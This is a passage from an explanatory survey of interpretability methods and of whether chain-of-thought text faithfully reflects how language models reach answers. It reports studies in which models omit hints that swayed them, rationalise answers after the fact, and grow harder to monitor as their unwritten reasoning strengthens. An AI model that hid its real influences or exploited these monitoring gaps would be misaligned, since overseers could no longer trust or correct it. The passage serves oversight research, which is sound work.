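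A low score shows only that the search found no suitable subspace of that size at that token and layer. The value may be elsewhere, or the model may not store it along fixed directions.

### Attribution graphs

The methods above test steps that someone has already proposed. An attribution graph can suggest steps to test. It uses a simplified version of the network made of features, with arrows showing how much each feature contributed to others on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used such graphs to trace the model's steps from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

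An arrow is evidence about the simplified network, so researchers still have to change the corresponding part of the real network to test whether the connection exists there. A missing arrow is weaker evidence, because the simplified network leaves out much of the computation.

Even a successful intervention may show less than it seems to. Goodfire gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar, the villain. An attribution graph pointed to 18 neurons. Without those neurons, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 24%. With 18 random neurons removed instead, the probability of "Scar" was 91%.

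Yavuz tested how many neurons such a change needs. In three smaller models, Yavuz copied the activity of 12 chosen neurons from a simpler question, whose answer was Simba, into the full riddle, and then tried all 4,096 combinations of those neurons. The smallest combinations that made the models prefer Simba had four, seven and eight neurons.

Across similar riddles, swapping all 12 neurons made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. However, copying activity from an unrelated riddle also removed most of the correct answer's lead. Even without a swap, the models' usual mistake on these riddles was to give the intermediate answer, so some of the effect may come from disrupting "Scar" rather than inserting "Simba".

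### A country that the model never writes

Merin combined these methods in a test that shows why researchers need more than one. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B three worked examples and then the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which the model completed without ever writing the country. The main test used 1,038 cities in 25 countries, and the model could place every city correctly and match it to the right capital.

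Merin first replaced the model's whole internal state at the last token of the city's name with the state for a city in another country. Doing this after any layer from 4 to 12 changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of prompts. When the new state came from a city in the same country, the answer stayed the same 99% of the time. The replacement stopped working by layer 24, after the relevant information had already reached later tokens.

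Replacing the state at the last token of the prompt, by contrast, had almost no effect up to layer 20. After layer 24 it always changed the answer, because by then the state held the capital.

These results show that there is something important at the city's token, but it could be the city's name rather than its country. To tell which, Merin averaged the internal states for the cities of each country. The differences between the 25 averages span 24 directions. Merin removed any overlap between those directions and the directions of the words in the cities' names, then swapped only what was left, so that a copied name couldn't explain the result. Merin always used one half of the cities to find the directions and the other half to test them.

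| Test | At the city's token | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Country identified from the internal state | 94–96% (from layer 8) | 92–100% (from layer 12) |
| Answer changed by swapping the whole state | 85% | 0% |
| Answer changed by swapping the country's directions | 79% | 0% |
| Answer changed by swapping the name's directions | 0% | 0% |
| Answer changed by swapping random directions | 0% | 0% |

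The table shows swaps made after layers 8, 12 and 16. The model uses the information about the country at the city's token. The country is just as easy to identify at the last token, but the answer doesn't depend on the information there up to and including layer 20. A probe would find the country at both tokens, so someone who relied on it might misidentify where the model takes the step.

The directions for country also worked in prompts about people. When Merin took the country part from a prompt about a person's birth country and put it into a prompt about a city, the model named the capital of the person's country in 52% of cases. This is good evidence that the directions represent a country and not just a group of city names. But country is a strong signal, and the same method may miss weaker ones.

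### Five questions about a computed value

Arithmetic is harder to test than geography because the numbers in the question determine the total. In one of Merin's problems, Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. A model that answers 47 without writing anything else may or may not have computed 60 on the way. Merin asks five questions about a candidate intermediate value such as 60.

1. Is it more than copies? Merin works out how well a probe could do from perfect copies of the inputs, and counts only what it achieves beyond that.
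2. Does it follow the operation? In a twin problem, someone takes stickers from Maya instead of giving them. The internal state should favour a + b in the original and a − b in the twin.
3. Is it more than mixing? A network can blend its inputs in ways that make many combinations readable, including ones it doesn't need. Merin built artificial states with such blends but no computed total, to see how high they would score by accident.
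4. Does it rank first among all the combinations of the inputs? The answer is only descriptive and doesn't affect the verdict.
5. Does the model use it? Merin swaps the value with that of a similar problem, after removing directions that belong to the copied inputs.

The second and third questions use the same score. In Ouro-1.4B, just before the last digit of the answer, Merin removed the variation that copies of the inputs and the answer could explain. On the addition problems, a + b accounted for 0.6% of the remaining variation and a − b for 0.4%, so the needed combination led by 0.2 points. On the subtraction problems, a − b accounted for 0.8% and a + b for 0.1%, a lead of 0.7 points. The score is the average lead divided by the needed combination's average share, 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64 (0.63 from the unrounded figures). The highest score in 420 artificial worlds was 0.19, and Merin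 had set the threshold at 0.30.

Ouro's internal state therefore follows the operation. But swapping the total changed the last digit as predicted in only about 4% of cases, against 0.3% for random directions, so it remains unclear whether Ouro uses the total. Nor can any probe establish whether Ouro computes 60 first, because the total is always the answer plus the number subtracted, here 47 + 13. Ouro might instead find the answer and combine it with a copy of the 13.

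Merin also checked whether the tests themselves worked. An early version of the operation question failed to detect a value that a model was just about to write, so Merin replaced it. The new version passed two fresh checks. In small networks, however, it also gave positive results at positions where a value was present but unused, so only the fifth question can establish that a model uses a value.

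### One network, many explanations

More than one explanation may pass even perfect tests. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

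The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to try every circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave perfect answers on their own. On average, each could be consistently interpreted as a series of logical steps in more than 500 ways. The researchers also took two proposed algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

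Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of interpreted circuits was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. But training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. A language model does many things with the same weights, so fewer explanations may fit its computations than fit those of a network trained on one function, but nobody can check this by trying every circuit in a large model.

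In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for competing circuits in GPT-2. In their test sentences, one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to name the receiver. They searched for one circuit and then for another, with a penalty for reusing connections. Both circuits always ranked the right name above the other, although they shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either.

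To test a circuit, Chen and colleagues set all the model's other connections to zero, which never happens in normal use. When they instead removed only one circuit, the rest of the model did no better than guessing between the two names, even though it still contained over 90% of the other circuit. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal, or a circuit that works alone doesn't do the same job inside the full network. The experiment shows that a working circuit isn't necessarily the only one, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally runs both.

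Results also depend on the level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components, such as whole blocks of neurons, are much the same across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

Several of these results concern where a step happens rather than which steps there are. In 17 of the 28 riddles where Yavuz's swap changed the preferred answer, either of two non-overlapping groups of neurons could change it. This makes it hard to list the essential neurons, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim that the model represents Simba on the way to Scar, because both groups could carry the same value. The tiny network is a more serious problem because different steps fitted it equally well.

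Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be the only one if it lets people predict and control a model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make identical predictions. It is reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct a model's mistakes about geography to accept an explanation that isn't unique. The case for accepting one is weaker for an overseer who wants to know whether a model has a hidden motive, because two explanations that give the same predictions on every tested input may give different ones on the next.

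### Mappings that fit anything

The condition for causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the translation τ may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some state that would lead to it.

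Roughly, a complicated enough translation can recover the input from the internal state, compute whatever the proposed steps require, and produce a new state that makes the network give the matching answer. The translation then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

Experiments confirm this. Sutter and colleagues used the same kind of sentences about givers and receivers, and proposed that a model first computes the order in which the names appear. With a flexible translation, this explanation scored 100% even on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

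Researchers usually respond by allowing only simple translations, such as rotations. As one of the language models learned the task, the score for simple translations rose roughly in line with the model's performance, as one would hope. But this restriction assumes that models store values along directions. Geiger and colleagues knew of no exception in a large language model trained on ordinary text, although small networks of another design store sequences in a way no rotation can reveal. Sutter and colleagues lean towards simple translations but say they can't formally justify the choice.

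A better safeguard is to test the translation on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues' flexible translation failed when they tried it on sentences with new names. Merin's country directions held up, working for people as well as cities. Llama's sums also held up when researchers moved them between months and ordinary addition. The proof does little to weaken results like these, because it guarantees only that some translation fits the cases already examined.

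### What researchers choose to look for

All these methods are better at finding steps that people can name. For a subspace search, someone has to propose a value to look for, and Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to try. Attribution graphs depend less on a prior guess, but a person still has to label and group the features. Nikankin and colleagues chose their types of arithmetic rule after looking at plots. If a model uses a value that people have no word for, researchers may record it as noise or give it the nearest familiar name.

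Published traces are also mostly successes. For example, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their successful traces come from that quarter. On the other prompts, the model may use similar steps that the tools missed, or computations that have no short description.

Some of this is easy to improve. Merin set the rules for most of the experiments before running them and published the unclear results along with the clear ones. Researchers could also trace a random sample of prompts and report how often they find nothing.

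For single values in short tasks, the evidence supports the internals view. Researchers can show, for example, that a model uses a country that is not written in the text, and they can distinguish where it uses the country from where the country is merely present. But the bottleneck view is right that this is not yet enough for oversight, because no current method can show that a model takes no steps beyond those the tests confirm.

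## Whether written reasoning produces the answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers a hard question, and overseers need to know whether that text produces the answer. Proponents of the bottleneck view expect it to produce at least part of the answer on hard tasks, while sceptics think the answer often comes from elsewhere.

The dispute mixes three questions, which can have different answers for the same chain of thought. Suppose a prompt contains a note saying that 36 + 59 is 95, and the model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" and answers 95. The first question is whether the written carry caused the answer, so that a different carry would have changed it. The second is whether the text mentions the note, if the note influenced the model. The third is whether a reader could use the text to predict what the model will do, for example with another sum.

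### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and others at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning causes its answer in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They let a model write its reasoning, altered that reasoning, and then checked whether the answer changed.

In one test, researchers cut off a model's written reasoning partway and had it answer. If the model gives the same answer after one line as after ten, the last nine lines probably had little effect on the answer. In another test, they inserted a mistake into a step and let the model continue from there. A model that relies on that step should end up with a different answer. They also replaced the reasoning with a row of dots. Every extra token gives the model another forward pass, so dots should help if the extra passes alone improve answers. The dots didn't raise accuracy,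 which suggests that the models benefited from the content of the reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the main finding this way: how far the text determined the answer varied greatly between tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) notes that such tests gave more signs of unfaithful reasoning in larger models. This may be because larger models can answer more of the questions without writing out any reasoning first.

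In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly and others tested whether the reasoning text a model trains on has to make sense. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes, using step-by-step traces from a standard search algorithm. Other models, trained on traces unrelated to their mazes, did about as well, and in some cases better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path.

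This is good evidence for the sceptics' claim that text can help a model without meaning what it appears to mean. The evidence applies less directly to models that first learned language from human writing, because the maze models only ever used their tokens for mazes.

### One altered digit

An unchanged answer after an inserted mistake is hard to interpret. The model may have ignored the step, or it may have read the step, detected the mistake and corrected it. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, tried to separate these cases at Brown University. They gave sums of two three-digit numbers to GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Such sums are easy enough that the model might not need to write anything. For 111 + 435, it splits the second number into 400, 30 and 5 and adds them in turn:

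111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

The researchers put 256 such chains into a standard format, changed a digit in one step, and looked at the next number the model wrote. For example, they changed "511 + 30" to "611 + 30". A model that uses the written number should continue with 641. If it writes 541, it got that number some other way.

Averaged across five steps, the model wrote the number that followed from the change 39.3% of the time. When it only had to copy the sum from the previous step, it copied the altered sum about half the time and wrote the original sum otherwise. Kang and colleagues infer that, at least half the time, the model had already determined its answer independently of the text. But the unaltered lines still led to 546, so the model could also have worked out the answer from them.

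Next, they altered a step in the model's reasoning and let it write the rest freely. They sorted 60 of the results by hand and had a language model sort all 3,072.

| What the model did after the altered step | Sorted by hand | Sorted by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that cancelled the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
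| Reasoned with the error but gave the right answer | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one case from the third row, the researchers made the model begin 252 + 175 with "252 + 500", and it continued with "− 325", which gives the correct total, 427. Kang and colleagues count this as a justification for an answer the model already had. However, a model can find 325 by subtracting 175 from 500, without first computing 427.

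The corrections in the first row are ambiguous too, because a model could write the same words for two different reasons. A model that writes "112 + 100 = 812? Wait" may have checked that line and found it wrong, or it may have found that 812 didn't fit an answer it had already computed.

### A test that changes what it measures

Kang and colleagues found that a single wrong digit can be enough to make a model switch to another route to its answer.

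They looked more closely at the step 511 + 30 = 541, where the model had followed the altered number only 21.1% of the time. They recorded the model's attention patterns on 20 other, unaltered sums, then forced it to use those patterns while it processed the altered chains. It followed the altered number 73.3% of the time. When they used patterns recorded from altered chains instead, it did so 14.7% of the time, so the increase didn't come just from fixing the attention patterns.

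The simplest explanation is that the model normally uses the written 511 but attends elsewhere if the number looks wrong. Another experiment fits this explanation. The researchers replaced the number inside the network, one layer at a time, instead of changing it in the text. Replacements in layers 5 to 19 usually produced the altered result, while earlier and later ones usually didn't. The first few layers may detect a wrong number early enough for later layers to avoid using it.

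If so, tests that alter the text will underestimate how much a model relies on unaltered text. This weakens the common sceptical argument that a step can't matter if changing it leaves the answer the same. But the effect was weaker at most other steps, and forcing a model's attention also puts the model in an unusual state. Kang and colleagues expect models to rely more on their text in harder tasks, but suspect that some justification after the fact will remain, because each step of a hard task is still easy.

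### Whether sub-answers come before the writing

Another way to test whether the written reasoning produces the answer is to find when the model first has each intermediate value. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After seeing three worked examples, the models restate the equations, write B = 5, substitute it and write A = 6. If a model already had 5 and 6 when it finished reading the question, its written steps would not have produced the answer.

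Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each variable at each token and layer, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. Before Qwen2.5-7B began writing, the best probe for B was correct in 50.5% of problems and the best probe for A in 17.9%. While the model was writing, the best probes reached 100% for B and 97.4% for A. All nine models followed this pattern. When the researchers added an equation that the answer didn't depend on, no probe identified its result more than 44% of the time, so Qwen2.5-7B doesn't seem to work out every value it could.

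Kudo and colleagues then used patching. Replacing the model's internal states in the written reasoning often changed the final answer, especially near the end of the reasoning, while replacing states in the question hardly changed it. They conclude that models compute their answers while writing and that the written reasoning faithfully reflects this computation.

The experiments support the claim that the final answer comes from the written text, but they provide less evidence about where that text comes from. Once a model has written B = 5, it doesn't need to return to the question, even if it had computed the 5 before it started writing. Kudo and colleagues leave the possibility of this earlier computation outside the scope of their study.

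Merin's *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* examined this question in Qwen2.5-7B. Merin first shortened the format so that the model wrote only "b = 5, a = 6", without restating the equations. Replacing the whole internal state at the end of b's equation in the question now changed the written b in 96% of cases. Replacing only the part of the state that held a digit copied from the question worked just as often, while replacing the part that seemed to hold b, with the copied digit removed, worked in 2%. The model therefore mostly passed on the digits to add rather than an early answer for b, though the test can't rule out that the state also held a weak version of the sum.

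Merin also had the model answer without any writing, which it did correctly for 69% of random problems. To see whether it carried a sub-answer forward, Merin paired problems that had the same answer but different sub-answers. For example:

- A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2, so B = 5 and A = 6
- A = 2 + B, B = 2 + 2, so B = 4 and A = 6

If the model carries B forward as a separate value, moving the second problem's B into the first should give 1 + 4 = 5, which is neither problem's answer. Merin replaced the whole state at all five tokens between B's equation and the token just before the answer, in every layer. This produced the predicted answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. Replacing the state at one of the digits in B's equation produced it in 88% to 90%.

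So the model can answer a two-step problem directly without carrying the sub-answer past its equation. In pairs with different answers, the same replacement produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, so the model may hold a weak version of the answer, or of something that determines it, shortly before it responds. These results are consistent with Kudo and colleagues' conclusion but don't prove it. The re-test covers only one of their nine models and only single-digit problems. When the model writes its reasoning, Merin's method also cannot show whether the model had the sub-answer beforehand.

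### Finding the lines that matter

Even if a chain of thought produces the answer, most of its lines might contribute nothing. Du and colleagues measured each line's contribution as its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

advantage = P(original answer, continuing after the line) − P(original answer, continuing from just before it)

Each probability is an estimate from having the model continue 50 times from that point. In a competition geometry problem, the model wrote a line suggesting it check the setup again, which didn't change the probability of reaching its eventual answer. A later line read almost the same but suggested checking the coordinates of point A. It raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42, because it led the model to a sign error.

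Du and colleagues collected 1,800 solutions to 180 maths problems from each of three small Qwen3 models. They called a line consequential if they were 95% sure it changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of the smallest model's lines were consequential. Nearly every solution to a problem from AIME, a difficult American competition, had at least one consequential line, while solutions to easier school problems more often had none, as the bottleneck view would predict.

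They then asked language models to pick out the consequential lines from the text. The judges did better than chance, and larger ones did better than smaller ones, but even the best scored nine times lower than the estimated ceiling. (The ceiling is below a perfect score because 50 continuations give only an estimate of each line's advantage.)

Training the judges for this task helped mostly with wrong solutions, where they reached about half the ceiling, compared with 10% to 20% of it for correct solutions. Du and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than the idea that solves a problem. The judges may also have learned a simple rule, since a model often commits to a wrong answer only in the line that states it.

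A line with a low advantage can still be necessary, so the 2% figure doesn't mean that the other 98% of lines are dispensable. For example, a capable model may evaluate part of a logical expression correctly every time it tries. Writing down that result doesn't raise the probability of the right answer, because the model was going to write it anyway, but a different result might have led to a wrong answer.

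Du and colleagues also found that turning on thinking mode raised the share of the smallest model's solutions that were likely to be right from the first line on, from 24% to 61%. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But each of the 50 continuations includes the writing still to come, so a high chance of success at the start doesn't show that the model could do without that writing. Similarly, a pupil who reliably gets long division right on paper is likely to succeed before starting, but still needs the paper to work out the answer.

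Other work suggests that some of the writing is unnecessary. Du and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Boppana and others, which found that models often keep writing long after settling on an answer. Language models that judge reasoning can also overlook missing steps. In *C2-Faith* (2026), three models scored chains of thought from which the researchers had deleted some of the middle steps, and all three gave the incomplete chains too much credit.

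### Hints that the text leaves out

A chain of thought may cause the answer and still omit something that influenced it. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and others added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young's account, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

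Young extended the test to 12 open models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of the six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged depending on the hint.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged when influential |
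|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong option to first place without adding any words, and it rarely changed an answer. The models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that appealed to consistency or authority. Young also cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1, working on logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

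Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of influential hints. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. QwQ-32B acknowledged 56.3% and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think acknowledged 81.0%, though both have 32 billion weights.

Young's acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A second judging method, which accepted any chain of thought containing certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of models, raised the overall rate to 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rate was 97.3% with this method and 53.9% with Claude as the judge. A chain of thought can mention the professor without acknowledging that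 the professor changed the answer. These percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models under one method than for measuring how much any model leaves out.

Readers who see only the final reply learn much less. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the influenced reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the replies did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its replies. Young calls this suppression, but short replies leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

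Written reasoning that leaves out a hint may still affect the answer. Du and colleagues examined both whether reasoning mentions a hint and whether it affects the answer. They gave a small reasoning model 100 moral judgements in which most people thought the writer was in the wrong, and added a cue suggesting the opposite. The model gave the verdict the cue suggested 95% of the time, compared with 37% without the cue. At least one line of reasoning affected the verdict in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% of responses with it. In most cases the cue appears to have determined the verdict before the model wrote anything, and even lines that mentioned the cue made no difference.

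### The same question asked both ways

Most users don't plant hints at false answers in their questions. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unmentioned influences in ordinary questions by asking each question twice, with the two things being compared swapped. If X and Y are at different latitudes, a model that answers "no" to both "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" has contradicted itself.

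One of their questions was whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the example they give, its stated reason was that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts, this time on the grounds that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Each argument seems acceptable alone, but together they suggest that the model was already inclined to answer "no" and generated reasons to fit that answer.

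Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 leading models on 4,834 such pairs, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did far worse on one question than the other, generally leaned towards "yes" or "no" on that kind of question, and made its mistakes in the direction of that lean.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
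| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

DeepSeek-R1's 0.37% here is not comparable with the 61% of influential hints it failed to mention in Chen's study. The 0.37% is a share of all pairs, most of which gave the model no occasion to contradict itself, while the 61% is a share only of cases where a hint had already changed the answer. Together the figures suggest that unmentioned influences seldom reverse a good model's answers to ordinary factual questions, but that when they do, the written reasoning is a poor guide to them.

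The wording of a question might also change which facts a model recalls, so a model could contradict itself without leaning towards one answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because probes could detect some of the lean before the reasoning began. More reasoning didn't always make models more faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became slightly less faithful when it was allowed 64,000 tokens of thinking instead of 1,024, because it invented grounds for answering some questions that it had previously declined for lack of information.

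### How well people report their own reasoning

People also leave out influences when they explain their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers choosing the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but almost all of them denied that its position had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explaining a choice often give a plausible theory of why someone would make it, rather than observing the cause directly.

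Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern (1998) found a similar gap in children doing sums such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child who sees that the fives cancel can answer at once, while a child who adds and subtracts needs several seconds. Nearly nine in ten of the second-graders began answering too fast to have calculated while still saying that they had, and described the shortcut only later.

These children were reasoning, and they reasoned better than their explanations suggested. So a model's mistaken account of how it got an answer doesn't show that it wasn't reasoning, or that it was trying to deceive anyone. Claude's account of carrying the 1 in 36 + 59 may be no more deceptive than the shoppers' praise for the right-hand stockings.

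But the shoppers and children explained themselves after the fact, as Claude did with its sum, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer. Working on paper is a closer comparison. Kang and colleagues point out that someone who writes out the steps for 4 + 7 has probably already recalled the 11, so the steps justify the answer but didn't produce it. For 204 + 597, the same person may need each line to get the next. The human studies therefore don't justify a lower standard for reasoning that a model uses to reach its answer.

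An omission in a model's written reasoning can do harm even if people's accounts of their own reasoning have similar gaps. Everyone's memory is imperfect, so auditors look for a receipt instead of relying on an accountant's recollection of a payment. If a model's text has the weaknesses of human testimony, overseers need similar ways to check it.

### What a reader can still predict

The hint studies measure what models fail to mention, but an overseer may still be able to infer it from the text. If a model abruptly gives an answer that its derivation doesn't support, a reader may suspect that it used a leaked answer key, even if the text never mentions one.

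METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025). It repeated the hint tests with clues that took some work to use. When a clue was too complicated for the model to use without writing out its reasoning, the text nearly always showed the model working on it. A remark that a professor prefers option C requires no working, so a model can follow it without the text showing it. Du and colleagues cite METR's report and a study by Emmons and others for the conclusion that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

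OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) measured how well a second model could detect particular properties of a model's behaviour. The second model did better when it could read the written reasoning than when it saw only the actions and final outputs, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Most leading models could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly.

Some arithmetic shows how this fits with low rates of acknowledgement. Suppose a model uses a leaked key for 10% of its answers, mentions the key in 25% of those cases, and never mentions it otherwise. A reader who sees the key mentioned knows that the model used it. If the text doesn't mention the key, the chance that the model used it is

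(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

which is hardly lower than the original 10%. If the model mentioned the key in 90% of cases, silence would reduce the chance to 1.1%. So at the lower rate, a clean text says almost nothing about a single answer.

Repeated use of the key is easier to detect than a single use. If the model uses the key ten times, with an independent 25% chance of mentioning it each time, the chance of at least one mention is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The calculation fails if the model consistently omits one kind of influence. GPT-OSS-120B, for instance, acknowledged only 16.7% of the influential hints about its own earlier answer, though its overall acknowledgment rate was among the highest of the models.

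Predicting how a model will answer a new question is harder than detecting how it answered an earlier one. A written reason can lead to the answer in one case without being a rule that the model follows in the next. For example, someone who believed Gemini's rule about hemispheres would expect it to say that the salt flat is south of the river, and would be wrong more often than not.

For tasks that need several dependent steps, the evidence favours the bottleneck view that the answer depends on the written reasoning, since models seem to use written intermediate results when they have them. The sceptics are right that the text can omit what decided the answer, and neither people nor other models can reliably identify the lines that mattered. Nearly all the direct tests of this dependence used arithmetic problems that a model could partly do without writing, so they probably understate how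 much models depend on text for harder tasks.

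## How much models can do without writing steps down

Models can add two small numbers in a single forward pass, but nobody expects them to plan a long cyberattack that way. The bottleneck view depends on where between these the limit lies. Its proponents think models can do too little unwritten reasoning to form most plans that would be dangerous, while sceptics think they can do enough to make their written reasoning misleading. Researchers now measure the limit directly, and it changed substantially in 2026.

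### Timing a model against a student

To measure unwritten reasoning, researchers give a model maths problems and make it answer at once, with no chain of thought. They also estimate how long a person would need for each problem. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did this in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), where "CoT" stands for chain of thought. He fitted a curve of this form to the results:

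P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs to solve a problem, and b sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as problems get longer. The time horizon, h, is the problem length at which the model succeeds half the time. For example, with h = 3.5 minutes and b = 1, a model would solve 78% of one-minute problems and 33% of seven-minute ones.

Greenblatt estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model he tested, and found that the horizon had been doubling about every nine months. Instead of timing people, he had Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical AIME participant would take, and he thought the estimates looked reasonable.

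If that trend had continued, the best models would have reached about seven minutes by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the results. The LessWrong essay *Astra is hard to monitor* gives AISI's estimate as about 30 minutes. Based on Astra's general abilities, its author had expected 5 to 9 minutes.

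AISI published more of its results in December. According to a Chinese news report on them, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing steps down, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before got past about six minutes. In the technical report accompanying the results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

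The comparison with six minutes is more informative than the one with Greenblatt's trend, because Greenblatt and AISI described their reference students differently and may have used different problems. A jump from 6 to 40 minutes is large enough to need an explanation. Astra may have seen some of the problems during training and remembered the answers. AISI raised this concern about its September estimate, which it produced in limited testing time. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off.

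### Why better prediction brings more unwritten reasoning

Pretraining is the first stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict text, and the result is a base model. Developers measure how well a base model predicts by its perplexity. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means that, on average, the model did as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress across companies and published OpenAI's figures as a start.

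In November 2026, Wang and others at OpenAI examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect how much models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Unwritten reasoning improved as base-model perplexity fell and with some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could instead increase control over the text. Wang and others call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

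A few weeks later, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled evidence from several developers and found the same strong correlation. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, lists some of the details. One check measured the perplexity of 25 open-weight models on an alignment team's internal code, documents and Slack messages, which those models are unlikely to have seen in training. Some Claude models wrote out reasoning even when they were supposed to answer at once. Draganover excluded models that did this on more than 10% of problems and marked such answers wrong for the rest. The post estimates that an internal OpenAI model has a horizon of 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) and that models will reach an hour in 2027 if the trend holds.

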